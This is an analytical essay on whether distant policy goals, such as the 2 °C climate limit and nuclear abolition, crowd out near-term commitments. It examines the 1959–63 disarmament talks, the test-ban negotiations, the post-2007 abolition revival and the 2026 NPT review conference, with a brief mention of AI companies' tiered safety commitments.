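# Whether a distant goal crowds out near-term commitments in policy communities

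## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

People who work on a large, slow policy problem often organize their work around one distant target, such as a world without nuclear weapons, the eradication of malaria, or net zero emissions by 2050. Critics think these targets do harm by drawing effort away from smaller steps that people could take this year. Defenders think most of those steps would never happen without the target. The disagreement occurs in disarmament, public health, schooling and climate policy. Lately it has also arisen over the safety promises of AI companies, which tie their strictest safeguards to AI abilities that seemed far off when the companies wrote the promises.

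Climate policy offers an example. At a UN conference in Cancún in 2010, governments adopted the goal of keeping global warming below 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. Some years later, the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel called the goal unattainable. They argued, in an article that National Geographic reported on, that pretending to pursue it had let governments ignore adaptation, which means preparing for unavoidable warming with measures such as sea walls, hardier crops and cooler buildings. In their argument, the 2 °C limit is the distant goal, and adaptation is the near-term work it displaced.

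A *policy community* is the officials, experts, campaigners, funders and companies who work on one policy problem and share an agenda. A *distant goal* is a single target, years or decades away, that a policy community organises its work around. An *interim commitment* is a promised action or result that falls due well before the distant goal does, such as a fund for sea walls by a set year. *Crowding out* happens when a distant goal causes a community to take less interim action than it would have taken without the goal. This is stricter than everyday usage. If a community announces a grand goal and then does very little, that alone doesn't show crowding out, because it might have done just as little without the goal.

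### How a distant goal could displace nearer work

The simplest way a distant goal could crowd out near-term commitments is by taking up limited attention. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) starts from the observation that governments have too much information. Interest groups, agencies, think tanks and citizens press far more problems on Congress than it can take up, and almost every problem that gets a hearing uses agenda space that another could have had. A problem can be left waiting without anyone deciding that it matters less, and the threshold for getting a hearing rises with the number of other problems on the agenda that year.

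The same steps apply to a policy community. Its members adopt a distant goal, and discussion of it fills conference sessions, staff time and press coverage. An interim measure that needs a new decision then fails to get one. Arguments over what the goal should be can also take up this time. In a summary from IIASA (2015), a research institute near Vienna, the climate researcher Joeri Rogelj and colleagues urged governments to proceed with cutting emissions and not let disputes about the end point delay the cuts.

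Jones and Baumgartner support the general point with half a century of congressional hearings, laws and budgets, in which attention tracked the severity of problems only loosely. Hearings on the economy followed public anxiety about the economy, and once the researchers controlled for that anxiety, they detected no separate effect of the unemployment rate. Congress took up poverty in the 1960s while the poverty rate was falling fast, and when the rate rose between 1978 and 1982, hearings and budgets did not increase in response. Limited agenda space explains only part of this pattern. In the statistical model for welfare, the ideology of Congress was the dominant factor. And the polling series that seems to show big issues crowding out small ones comes from a question about the single most important problem facing the country, so a respondent who worried about both war and poverty could name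 only one.

Other findings in the book suggest when limited attention should affect interim work. Federal spending on crime and justice kept growing long after the press and public had lost interest, because the agencies and programmes already existed. Interim work with an office and a budget line should therefore survive a loss of attention better than work that still needs approval. Congress also hands most issues to specialised sub-units that work in parallel, and a large policy community can similarly assign one team to the distant goal and another to next year's measures. Jones and Baumgartner studied unrelated problems competing for one legislature's attention, whereas a distant goal and its interim steps belong to the same problem, so a hearing on one may well turn into a hearing on the other.

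Even when attention shifts away from an issue, concern about it may persist. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the sudden arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment, in which an outside event takes the place of a laboratory treatment. As attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. If policy communities behave the same way, an interim measure that drops off the agenda keeps its supporters and could return.

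Substitution concerns political credit, unlike limited attention, which concerns time. Voters, campaigners and other governments want to see a government take a problem seriously, and announcing an ambitious goal is an easy way to satisfy many of them at once. Once the government has the credit, it has less to gain from the expensive measure that would otherwise have earned it. In *This is the only climate target that really matters*, a comment on the 2015 Paris climate agreement, Oliver Geden describes politicians who treat talk, decisions and action as separate activities, each with its own audience to please. Most governments are progressive when they talk and decide but cautious when they act. UN climate targets have served, in Geden's phrase, as "a substitute for action".

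A temperature limit suits this purpose unusually well. It applies to the whole Earth, and no scientific formula divides the burden fairly among countries, so any government can declare its own policies consistent with the limit, and no government is accountable if the world exceeds it. Geden points to the gap in the Paris Agreement, which pairs a pledge to stay well below 2 °C with voluntary national plans that would let global emissions rise until 2030 and probably lead to 3 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100.

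*Governing by targets* (Morseletto, Biermann and Pattberg, 2016) traces how the limit reached that condition. It divides the history of the 2 °C target into four phases: framing, consolidation and diffusion, adoption, and "disembeddedness". Scientists and the European Union did the early work on the target, which was then supposed to prescribe policy. Other governments gradually accepted it without much debate about the measures it would require. After the UN endorsed it, the target became largely symbolic, with no shared agenda or mutually binding cuts attached. This history fits substitution, but it would also fit a case where the target became a symbol and displaced nothing, because emissions policy went on exactly as it would have anyway.

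In experiments reported in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein asked people whether they would implement a carbon tax. When the tax was the only option, 70.3% supported it. When participants could also choose a green-energy "nudge", a measure that steers people's choices without taxing or banning anything, far fewer supported the tax, either alone or together with the nudge. Six studies found the same pattern. In a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, Hagmann attributes it to many people seeing the small measure as a replacement for the large one, although its designers meant it as an addition. The studies show that offering a small measure can reduce support for a larger one, but they don't show that a distant goal has this effect, because the nudge was itself a near-term step.

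Back-loading means scheduling most of the required progress just before the deadline. It is more tempting when the person who sets a target won't be the one who has to meet it. An official who sets a target thirty years out would face the political backlash from every early measure but will have retired by the time the target falls due, so the easier plan is to require little now and leave most of the work to successors.

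A distant goal does not guard against this. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and promises to reach zero in thirty years. On a straight-line plan, it cuts about 3.3 units every year. On a back-loaded plan, it cuts one unit a year for twenty years and then eight a year for the last ten. Both plans reach zero on the promised date, so the goal does not distinguish them, even though the back-loaded plan emits 2,200 units in total and the straight-line plan 1,500. An interim commitment to reach, say, 67 units a year by year ten would expose the difference.

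Martha Finnemore and Michelle Jurkovich make the political version of the claim in *The Politics of Aspiration* (2020), arguing that leaders can use an aspiration to dodge accountability and postpone action. Their article is theoretical and doesn't establish how often this happens. A schedule that leaves most of the work to the end is only a warning sign of crowding out. It can be sensible if the necessary tools will be much cheaper in ten years, and a government with no target might have scheduled nothing at all. Laboratory experiments with early and late deadlines isolate the effect of distance better than any national plan can.

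Committed people can also hold up interim action by rejecting partial steps as rivals to the goal. A campaigner who wants the full goal may expect that once a modest measure passes, the public will consider the problem handled and moderates will stop pushing. The campaigner then opposes the measure or declines to help, and it fails for lack of support from the people who care most. No one involved is cynical or inattentive. The carbon-tax experiments suggest the fear has some basis, since offering a small measure reduced support for the large one. But they tested individuals on a hypothetical choice, and a legislature that has passed a weak law may find a stronger one easier to pass next time.

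Whether a distant goal crowds out near-term commitments depends largely on whether the two compete. Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020), in *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, examine a parallel accusation, that promoting human rights crowds out development or equality. They point out that such a trade-off requires the two aims to be substitutes. If the aims are complements, so that progress on one tends to bring progress on the other, promoting the first helps the second. Many interim steps complement the distant goal because they are part of it, as dismantling a thousand warheads is part of dismantling all of them. Sea walls are not part of holding warming to 2 °C, and they draw on some of the same public money as emission cuts. A distant goal would therefore probably displace work like sea walls more easily than work like warhead cuts, unless the goal's advocates come to see partial cuts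 as an obstacle to it.

### What a distant goal could add

The mobilising claim is also causal, but it holds that the goal makes more happen early. Part of the argument is that a distant goal helps to recruit people. Finnemore and Jurkovich treat aspiration as a distinct kind of politics, built on lofty goals, change over time and the ability to imagine a transformed world. Skilled politicians and campaigners use it to bring people into a cause and get them to agree. Few people give up their evenings for a four per cent improvement. Parties who would fight over any particular measure can often sign a shared statement of where they want to end up, and signing it gives them a reason to keep meeting.

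A single long-term goal also helps governments coordinate. A post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, argues that the world cannot work with many long-term global goals at once. Negotiators need one indicator that covers the many risks of climate change, so that they can add up everyone's efforts and judge whether the total is adequate. Without a shared indicator, each government could pick the measure on which it looks best. Victor objects that a single number misleads. When average surface temperature had barely risen for 16 years, the deep ocean, which stores most of the extra heat, was still warming. Both points can be true, and a community that adopts one indicator gives up some accuracy to reach agreement.

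A distant goal also changes decisions about expensive first steps, including this year's construction budget. A coal plant or a badly insulated building lasts for decades. Either may seem reasonable to a planner who looks five years ahead, but one who accepts that emissions must eventually reach zero has to ask whether the plant will close before it has paid for itself. Used like this, the goal is a *forcing function*, a public target or rule that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone.

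Geden criticizes temperature limits but also makes this last argument, and goes further by claiming that complex long-term policy works only with ambitious goals. Geden objects to vague goals, and considers a goal useful if it is precise, attainable, motivating and can be checked by outsiders. Zero emissions meets this standard and 2 °C does not, because anyone can see whether the emissions of a country, city or company are going up or down. Geden cites the precedent of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, in which governments agreed to phase out particular substances rather than aim for a target state of the atmosphere. If Geden is right, a goal's distance may matter less than whether each member of the community can work out from it what to do next.

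Defenders of the 2 °C limit also say that it worked. In a rebuttal of its critics in Climate Home News' *UN climate change talks*, they credit the limit with considerable political action at national, regional and global level, and say that the pressure it created led to the negotiations for a new global agreement. They don't blame the limit where action has fallen short. Their argument relies on some action having followed the goal. But governments had been negotiating over climate change since before 1992, long before they adopted the limit, and some of the later action would surely have come without it.

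### The comparison that matters

Critics and defenders therefore need the same kind of evidence. Strezhnev and colleagues argue that human rights researchers who claim a well-meant intervention backfired should meet the standard they would demand of a claim that it succeeded. Too few of these researchers ask whether the governments that behaved badly would have done so without the intervention.

A distant goal crowds out interim action if less of it takes place over some period than would have taken place without the goal, and mobilises it if more does. Suppose a health ministry adopts a thirty-year goal, promises ten new clinics in the first five years and opens four. If it would have opened two without the goal, the goal added two clinics, but if it would have opened six, the goal crowded out two. The comparison doesn't involve the ten promised clinics, so slow progress and missed interim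 targets don't by themselves show whether the goal crowded out action. The test measures the net effect, so if a goal brings in new funders but also absorbs the ministry's best staff, both effects count.

Nobody observes A₀, and a suggestive pattern is a poor substitute for it. Strezhnev and colleagues reviewed studies of "counteraction", in which a government improves on the right that outsiders are watching and compensates with abuses elsewhere. Most of those studies showed only that one outcome improved and another worsened after outside pressure. The pressure could have affected the second outcome in some other way, without the government deliberately trading one for the other. When the three researchers reanalyzed two prominent findings of this type, they found only weak evidence for counteraction. Similarly, if a policy community talks more about its distant goal while its interim work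 declines, those two trends don't by themselves show that the goal crowded out the work.

Those trends could have several other causes. The interim step may cost too much, hurt a group with the power to block it, or require technology that doesn't exist. Jones and Baumgartner note that some serious problems get little attention because no one has a solution to offer. Each cause would leave different evidence. If cost is the reason, the step should lag just as badly in places that never adopted the goal. If the obstacle is technical, action should pick up once the technology is available, even if the goal stays the same. If a powerful group is responsible, it was probably fighting the step before anyone proposed the goal.

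The most troublesome rival explanation is that people adopt a distant goal because action has already stalled. Negotiators who cannot agree on who should cut what may still agree on a temperature limit, without setting obligations to meet it. The record would then show an ambitious goal and little action, as crowding out predicts, even though the stall came first. The account in Morseletto and colleagues, where governments accepted 2 °C with little debate about measures, could easily fit this explanation.

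Victor and Kennel's charge about adaptation looks weaker in this light. They describe a plausible mechanism but offer no comparison. Sea walls are expensive and their benefit may be decades away, so governments might have neglected them even without the 2 °C limit. The charge would have more support if adaptation spending fell, or stopped growing, where politicians took up the limit most eagerly.

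The easiest check is to compare near-term commitments in the years before a goal is announced with those in the years after. The record needs to be long enough on both sides to show the existing trend. Other things also change at the same time, so a recession that begins in the year of the announcement will look like crowding out.

Comparing places that adopted the goal with places that did not removes the effect of shocks that hit everyone, but it introduces selection bias. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, showed how badly this bias can mislead. States comply with most of their treaties, but a high compliance rate often means only that the treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. With distant goals, the bias can run in either direction. The comparison will make the goal look too effective if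 the keenest governments adopt it first, and not effective enough if governments that are making little progress adopt it as a consolation.

A third comparison is between a near target and a far one within the same organisation, where both have the same leadership, budget and culture. If work on the far target starts late and slips while work on the near one stays on schedule, distance is a plausible cause, though far targets also tend to be harder. But this shows only that people postpone distant work. Evidence of crowding out would have to show that the near work suffers once the far target appears. Researchers can apply both checks to AI companies' tiered safety commitments, since a single company promises some safeguards for models it already has and others for models it has yet to build.

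## Nuclear disarmament: the total disarmament talks of 1959 to 1963 and the later goal of abolition

Governments have twice put the elimination of nuclear weapons near the centre of their arms diplomacy. Between 1959 and 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated, at least formally, over a plan to abolish almost all weapons and armies. From 2007 four former American officials, and then President Barack Obama, revived the narrower aim of a world without nuclear weapons. In both periods diplomats also worked on smaller measures, such as limits on nuclear testing and on the number of warheads. Researchers can check how often opponents refused these measures because of the larger goal, since the measures have dates and their opponents usually gave reasons.

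### The Soviet plan and the Ten-Nation Committee

On 18 September 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed to the UN General Assembly that every state disband its armed forces within four years. Diplomats called the idea *general and complete disarmament*. States would keep only police units with light firearms, and would close their war ministries, general staffs and military bases. They would give up nuclear weapons in the last of three stages. Britain's foreign secretary had outlined a more cautious three-stage plan the day before, but Khrushchev's speech overshadowed it.

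According to Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, Khrushchev also used the speech to offer five smaller measures in case the West was not ready for the whole plan. They included a nuclear-free zone in Central Europe, a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and an agreement to prevent surprise attack. Khrushchev also wanted an immediate end to nuclear testing. Soviet diplomats had similarly followed sweeping plans with more limited ones at the League of Nations between 1927 and 1934.

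Two months later the General Assembly endorsed the goal in Resolution 1378. It asked governments to work out measures leading towards general and complete disarmament "in the shortest possible time" and referred the British and Soviet plans to a new Ten-Nation Disarmament Committee, which had five members from each bloc.

That committee provides the best evidence for crowding out in this period. When it met in Geneva in March 1960, the Soviet side insisted on discussing only the Soviet plan, arguing that no other plan met the Assembly's mandate. The Western plan was closer to a staged set of partial measures. Soviet-bloc delegates said they would discuss those measures if the West first admitted that it did not want to negotiate on comprehensive disarmament. That would have been embarrassing so soon after the resolution, and the West did not admit it. At the April recess, the Soviet bloc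 was still pledging itself to the total plan while the West was still asking for progress on specific steps. On 27 June the Polish chairman refused to let Western delegates speak, declared the conference over, and walked out with the rest of the bloc.

Even without the plan for total disarmament, the ten nations would probably not have agreed on many smaller measures, because they were also divided over inspection. The West wanted inspectors in place before anyone disarmed, and the Soviet government would admit them only as disarmament went ahead. The same dispute had hindered talks on partial measures in 1957. In May 1960, during the committee's recess, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed.

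### Measures that went ahead anyway

On 1 December 1959, eleven days after the Assembly's resolution, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which reserved the continent for peaceful purposes and banned military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests there. The treaty shows that states could agree on a partial measure while the plan for total disarmament was under discussion. But it is a weak test of whether that plan crowded out partial measures, because no signatory had to give up a weapon it relied on and the negotiations had begun in 1958, well before Khrushchev's speech.

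A ban on nuclear testing is a better example because it affected weapons that all three nuclear powers were still developing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban in a separate conference since October 1958, and all three had stopped testing by early November that year. The main difficulty was that instruments could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake, so the West wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites.

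These talks made some of their best progress as the Ten-Nation Committee collapsed. In July 1960, a month after the walkout, the three powers agreed that the treaty should cover all tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and space, and underground tests above a set seismic magnitude. The Soviet delegate had just proposed a specific number of yearly inspections for the first time, offering three when the West wanted twenty.

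The treaty that the three governments signed in 1963 avoided the inspection problem by not banning underground tests. The West had offered a similar treaty four times before.

| Western offer | Soviet reply |
|---|---|
| April 1959: ban tests in the atmosphere and under water first, and deal with the rest later | No; Khrushchev preferred a fixed number of inspections each year |
| February 1960: ban all tests except those too high or too small to monitor | Yes in outline, if all sides also paused small underground tests for four to five years |
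| September 1961: ban atmospheric tests, with no international inspectors | No, because underground tests could continue |
| August 1962: choose between a limited ban and a full ban with inspection | A limited ban, but with an open-ended pause on underground tests |

The Soviet Union first refused a limited test ban five months before Khrushchev proposed total disarmament. In the later replies, as Clemens and Griffiths describe them, the sticking point was underground testing. Soviet diplomats had four good opportunities to say that the plan for total disarmament was holding up a limited ban, but they apparently did not.

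In June 1961, the Soviet government openly used the distant goal of general disarmament to block an interim step, a full ban on nuclear tests. When Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna that month, the Soviet government argued that international inspection would amount to espionage unless general disarmament came with it, and proposed turning to that "main, cardinal question" instead. On 12 June, its delegates in Geneva told the West to either accept Soviet terms for a test ban or merge the test-ban talks into the broader disarmament talks.

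I would be wrong to take that at face value, however, because the Soviet position had started to harden months earlier.

In March 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its agreement to a single administrator for the inspection body and demanded three, each with a veto. In April Khrushchev told the columnist Walter Lippmann that the West was not ready for a test ban. On 1 September the Soviet Union began testing again. A government preparing to test has reason to stall, and the plan for total disarmament gave the Soviet Union a respectable way to do that. Governments could also tie one measure to another without a distant goal. In 1957 the West refused to separate a test ban from other measures, including a halt to making nuclear material for weapons, and it dropped such conditions only in January 1959.

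### What the 1961 principles allowed

While the test ban talks deteriorated, John McCloy of the United States and Valerian Zorin of the Soviet Union negotiated privately about how to restart the disarmament talks. They agreed on eight principles, which their governments sent to the United Nations General Assembly as the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961). Most of the principles concern the programme for total disarmament, which was to proceed in stages with time limits. Each stage was to begin only after a review had confirmed that states had completed the one before.

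Under Principle 8, negotiators were to seek the widest possible agreement at the earliest possible date. They could agree on individual measures before the whole programme was ready, but work on these had to go ahead "without prejudicing progress on agreement on the total programme", and the measures had to "facilitate and form part of that programme". These conditions made partial measures subordinate to the total programme, and a delegate who disliked a measure could object that it failed either condition.

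American officials did not think the text committed them to much. According to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk described it as "not a disarmament agreement or plan" but a statement of principles for later talks. The text also left the old dispute over inspection unresolved. Zorin would let inspectors count the weapons a state destroyed, but not check how many it had kept.

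A new committee of eighteen nations took over in March 1962, though France stayed away. The committee reserved its full sessions for general and complete disarmament, and set up one subsidiary body for partial measures and another for the test ban. Soviet diplomats feared that interim work would crowd out the goal, and warned that partial measures "should not divert the attention" of members from their principal task. To some extent this happened, since the full sessions spent much of their time on the test ban. The body for partial measures did worse, as procedural wrangling kept Poland's plan for a nuclear-free zone in Central Europe from getting a formal hearing.

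The committee had a Soviet draft treaty from March 1962 and an American outline from April. In its first stage, the Soviet draft would have destroyed all missiles, bombers and other means of delivering nuclear weapons, and closed all foreign bases. This would have left the United States without its main deterrent. The American plan would have cut major armaments by about 30 per cent in the first stage and 35 per cent in each of the next two. Soviet negotiators accepted those percentages in July, but for all arms, not just major ones. In September they offered to let both powers keep a small number of missiles until the end of the second stage. When Western delegates asked for details, the Soviet delegate told them to accept the idea in principle first.

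Clemens and Griffiths conclude that the Soviet government probably did not expect serious negotiation over its 1957 to 1962 plans for total disarmament. It put them forward mainly as propaganda, while the more serious talks dealt with partial measures. If they are right, the plans featured in many speeches but took little of the effort needed for a test ban. They also suggest that the plans may have helped a little by making partial measures look less improbable.

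One small measure, a direct line between Moscow and Washington, does seem to have been delayed by the larger disarmament plan. In July 1962 the Soviet government endorsed rapid communications between heads of government as part of its revised disarmament position. The following April its delegate accepted the American proposal for a direct line "immediately, without waiting for general and complete disarmament", and the two governments signed the agreement in June 1963. The delegate's wording suggests that the line had until then been tied to the larger plan. But the Cuban missile crisis, which came between the two Soviet statements, had given both governments a much stronger reason to want the line.

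The test ban followed within weeks. The two sides were still arguing over inspections under a full ban. The Soviet Union offered two or three a year, and the West asked for seven. On 2 July Khrushchev announced that he would accept a limited ban without a pause in underground tests. He wanted a non-aggression pact alongside it but settled for a promise to consult about one. The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. Its preamble still names general and complete disarmament as their principal aim.

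### The arms control alternative

By then a group of American and British writers had stopped judging proposals against the goal of total disarmament. In autumn 1960 *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, devoted an issue to what it called arms control. Two books followed in 1961, *Strategy and Arms Control* by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, and *The Control of the Arms Race* by Hedley Bull.

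Schelling and Halperin began from the fact that enemies can share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants. They considered a measure worth having if it made war less likely, limited the damage if war came, or reduced the cost of preparing for it. Whether it left fewer weapons was secondary. If each side's missiles stand in the open, where a surprise attack could destroy them, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis, and a false alarm might start a war. If both sides put their missiles in submarines, neither gains much by going first and both can afford to wait, so the world might be safer even with more missiles. Bull added the political objection that states arm because they have quarrels and could rearm after total disarmament if the quarrels continued.

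*Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) makes the same distinction between disarmament, which significantly lowers the level of arms, and arms control, which reduces the risk of accidental or miscalculated war or makes such a war less terrible. The distinction affects which interim commitments a negotiator can accept. Missiles in submarines could hardly "form part of" a programme to abolish missiles, so a negotiator who took principle 8 literally would have to reject them, while one who followed Schelling and Halperin could judge each measure on its merits.

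These writers found the total plan a useful contrast to their own ideas, but other events also prompted them. East-West conferences of experts had already met in 1958 on test detection and surprise attack. The American government backed both approaches. On 25 September 1961 Kennedy presented a detailed plan for general and complete disarmament to the United Nations, and the next day he signed the law that created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

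### How much the Cold War explains

Both powers maintained a plan for total disarmament throughout these years, but progress on partial measures varied. The test ban talks advanced in 1960, broke down in 1961 and succeeded in 1963. A constant goal cannot by itself explain those changes. Relations between the two powers fit the timing better. The talks broke down during the confrontation over Berlin, and the agreements came after the Cuban crisis had frightened both governments and as the Soviet Union was falling out with China.

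Even in the summer of 1961, when McCloy and Zorin were supposed to be discussing principles, the conflict between their governments came up before disarmament did. *Problems of Disarmament* (1961), a record of a conversation between Khrushchev and McCloy that July, opens with Khrushchev complaining that Kennedy had just delivered an ultimatum.

Bloomfield and his co-authors looked for the causes of Soviet policy in the military balance, relations with the West and China, the economy, and disputes within the leadership. They drew cautious conclusions because their evidence was only circumstantial and all of these factors were changing at once. The same caution applies to the goal of total disarmament, which could have steadily hindered every measure without causing visible shifts in Soviet policy. The record shows one committee that made no progress, one ultimatum over a full test ban, and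 a hotline that may have been delayed by nine months, but no limited measure that both sides wanted and lost because of the plan for total disarmament.

Arms control did better in the following decade, as total disarmament faded from serious negotiation. This could suggest that the larger goal had been crowding out nearer-term agreements, although the two powers also had more nearly equal arsenals by then and more reason to limit them. The goal survived in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The states that had nuclear weapons promised to pursue disarmament in good faith, and this long-term promise helped persuade other states to make an immediate commitment not to acquire them.

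### The revival of abolition

In January 2007 George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn published "A World Free of Nuclear Weapons" in the *Wall Street Journal*. Shultz and Kissinger had been secretaries of state, Perry a secretary of defense and Nunn a leading senator on military affairs, so they were hard to dismiss as peace campaigners. They argued that deterrence was becoming more dangerous and less effective as more states acquired nuclear weapons and terrorists tried to. They called for both abolition and a list of immediate steps, because they thought other countries would not see the steps as fair or urgent without the goal, or the goal as realistic without the steps.

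Obama adopted the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons in a speech in Prague on 5 April 2009, while promising to keep an effective arsenal as long as any existed. A year later the United States and Russia signed New START. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, the treaty limited each side to deploying 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers to carry them, and allowed on-site inspections.

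START I was due to expire in December 2009, and any American president would have faced pressure to replace it. The Prague speech therefore did not create the occasion for New START, though its goal of abolition may have made the negotiators more ambitious or got them started sooner.

The years before Prague are more informative. In *Eyes on the Prize*, written before New START, James Doyle, an analyst who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, listed steps that most experts already favoured, including ratifying the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, cutting the American and Russian arsenals below 1,000 warheads each, and guarding weapons and materials better. He observed that since 2000 the United States had either opposed several of the core steps or made no effort to achieve them. For most of those years abolition was not on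 the American government's agenda, so the goal cannot have displaced the steps.

Some of the near-term steps went ahead after Prague. New START came into force, and Obama began a series of summits on securing nuclear material. Others stalled. The Senate, which had rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, did not vote on it again under Obama, and Pakistan blocked talks on ending production of weapons material. Perkovich (2014), in *Nuclear Zero After Crimea*, blames Senate Republicans for part of the failure, because they were determined to stop new treaties and would not discuss limits on missile defence that might have drawn in Russia and China. In 2013 it was Obama, the advocate of abolition, who proposed cutting deployed warheads by up to a further third, and Russia did not take up the offer.

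### Distraction or necessity

The sharpest argument over crowding out concerned the book *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), in which George Perkovich and James Acton examined what governments would have to do just before and just after they gave up their last weapons. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, later published a volume of responses from critics and supporters.

Several of the critics objected to the subject itself. In their reply, *Is Exploring Abolition a Distraction or a Necessity?*, Perkovich and Acton (2010) name four who said most clearly that attention to abolition draws experts away from practical moves against nuclear terrorism, proliferation and use. Two were Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, and Ian Hore-Lacy, who worked for the nuclear power industry's international association. The other two, Doyle and the political scientist Scott Sagan,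 also thought that discussing abolition could help motivate near-term steps.

In the essay, Doyle supports abolition as a long-term goal but thinks that a study of the endgame takes the focus off "the real prize", better nuclear security now. Terrorists who want to die cannot be deterred, so governments have to deny them weapons and material by keeping smaller stockpiles under better guard. Governments can do this without deciding whether to eliminate all nuclear weapons.

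Doyle's other complaint has more force. Perkovich and Acton had written that the nuclear-armed states could not collectively envisage a ban until they had resolved or stabilised their conflicts over places such as Taiwan and Kashmir. Doyle objected that this turned an inquiry into the far future into an obstacle. Britain and France have no part in those disputes, and the United States could keep its commitment to Taiwan with a fraction of its arsenal. But once experts have said that abolition must wait for peace over Taiwan, a reluctant government can say that cuts must wait too, though Doyle does not name one that did. The distant goal would then delay nearer steps because its preconditions would be applied to them as well, much as Soviet diplomats in 1961 made inspection of a test ban depend on general disarmament.

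Jonathan Schell, who had been writing in favour of abolition since the 1980s, took the opposite view. Schell argued that without a clear goal, the world would never find the political will to go beyond half-measures that left too many dangers in place. Schell also criticised the book, but for dwelling on security problems in a way that weakened the goal. There is some historical support for Schell's view of the goal's importance. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both spoke in favour of abolition, and in 1987 they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. But Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had agreed on limits in 1972 without that ambition, so not every useful step requires the goal.

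In their reply, Perkovich and Acton concede points to both sides. They accept that small steps can do much good even when abolition isn't the goal, but they still think the goal "helps more than it hurts", provided that governments discuss it alongside practical measures. They also accept a warning from one contributor, Achilles Zaluar, that nuclear-armed states could overwhelm everyone else with technical objections and then refuse to explain them, citing secrecy. These conditions are sensible, but neither Perkovich and Acton nor the critics they answer compare what happened with the goal to what happened without it.

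Harald Müller, another contributor, doubted that anyone could plan the last stage so far in advance. When the Soviet Union agreed in 1986 to admit foreign observers to its military exercises, nobody foresaw that the process would end in German unification. Each step changed what was possible next. If disarmament works the same way, near-term measures help achieve the distant goal more than a detailed plan for that goal helps achieve near-term measures.

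### Step by step, or a ban first

Among governments, the nuclear-armed states and most of their allies favoured a step-by-step approach, in which the test ban treaty would come into force, states would stop making material for weapons, and the United States and Russia would cut their arsenals further. Many other governments had lost patience with this approach. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use them. It took effect in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

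Opponents of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons call it a distraction that weakens the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and removes no warheads. Its supporters reply that incremental steps have become the distraction, since a government can keep promising the next step without ever discussing abolition. They have a case, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been open for signature since 1996 and is still not in force, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has produced no treaty in that time.

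Those dates are also evidence that the prohibition treaty did not crowd out the near-term steps. The steps had stalled two decades before the treaty existed, and campaigners wanted the treaty largely because of that stall. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa, which helped to lead the negotiations, had all ratified the test ban treaty by 2000, so their support for abolition did not come at the expense of the test ban. The steps needed the United States, Russia, China and Pakistan, none of which was working on the prohibition treaty.

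### After New START

By 2014, according to Perkovich, the idea of eliminating nuclear weapons had "nearly evaporated from international politics". Russia had seized Crimea, and China and Japan were confronting each other over islands in the East China Sea. The goal's decline is a rough test of the critics' claim that it drew effort away from near-term work. If they were right, that work should have picked up once the goal faded.

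The United States and Russia have not agreed on further cuts since 2010. They extended New START in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time, but that the United States was not interested because China was building up its own arsenal. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) described in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, with little agreement about what should follow.

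The NPT review conference that spring went no better, ending on 22 May after four weeks without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran. Lederer (2026), in *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, recalls that Russia blocked agreement in 2022. The delegates did not break up over abolition. The last review conference to reach agreement was in 2010, a year after Prague, when abolition had its strongest backing.

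One change to the draft agreement at the 2026 nonproliferation talks looks like what the critics describe. An early version called on the United States and Russia to start negotiating a successor to New START, but Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that this call was gone by the last day. The draft still reaffirmed the commitments of earlier conferences, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Old, general promises were easier to leave in than a specific, immediate one, but nothing suggests that enthusiasm for abolition pushed the request out. The association, which campaigns for arms control, blames the treaty's five nuclear-armed members for resisting new steps.

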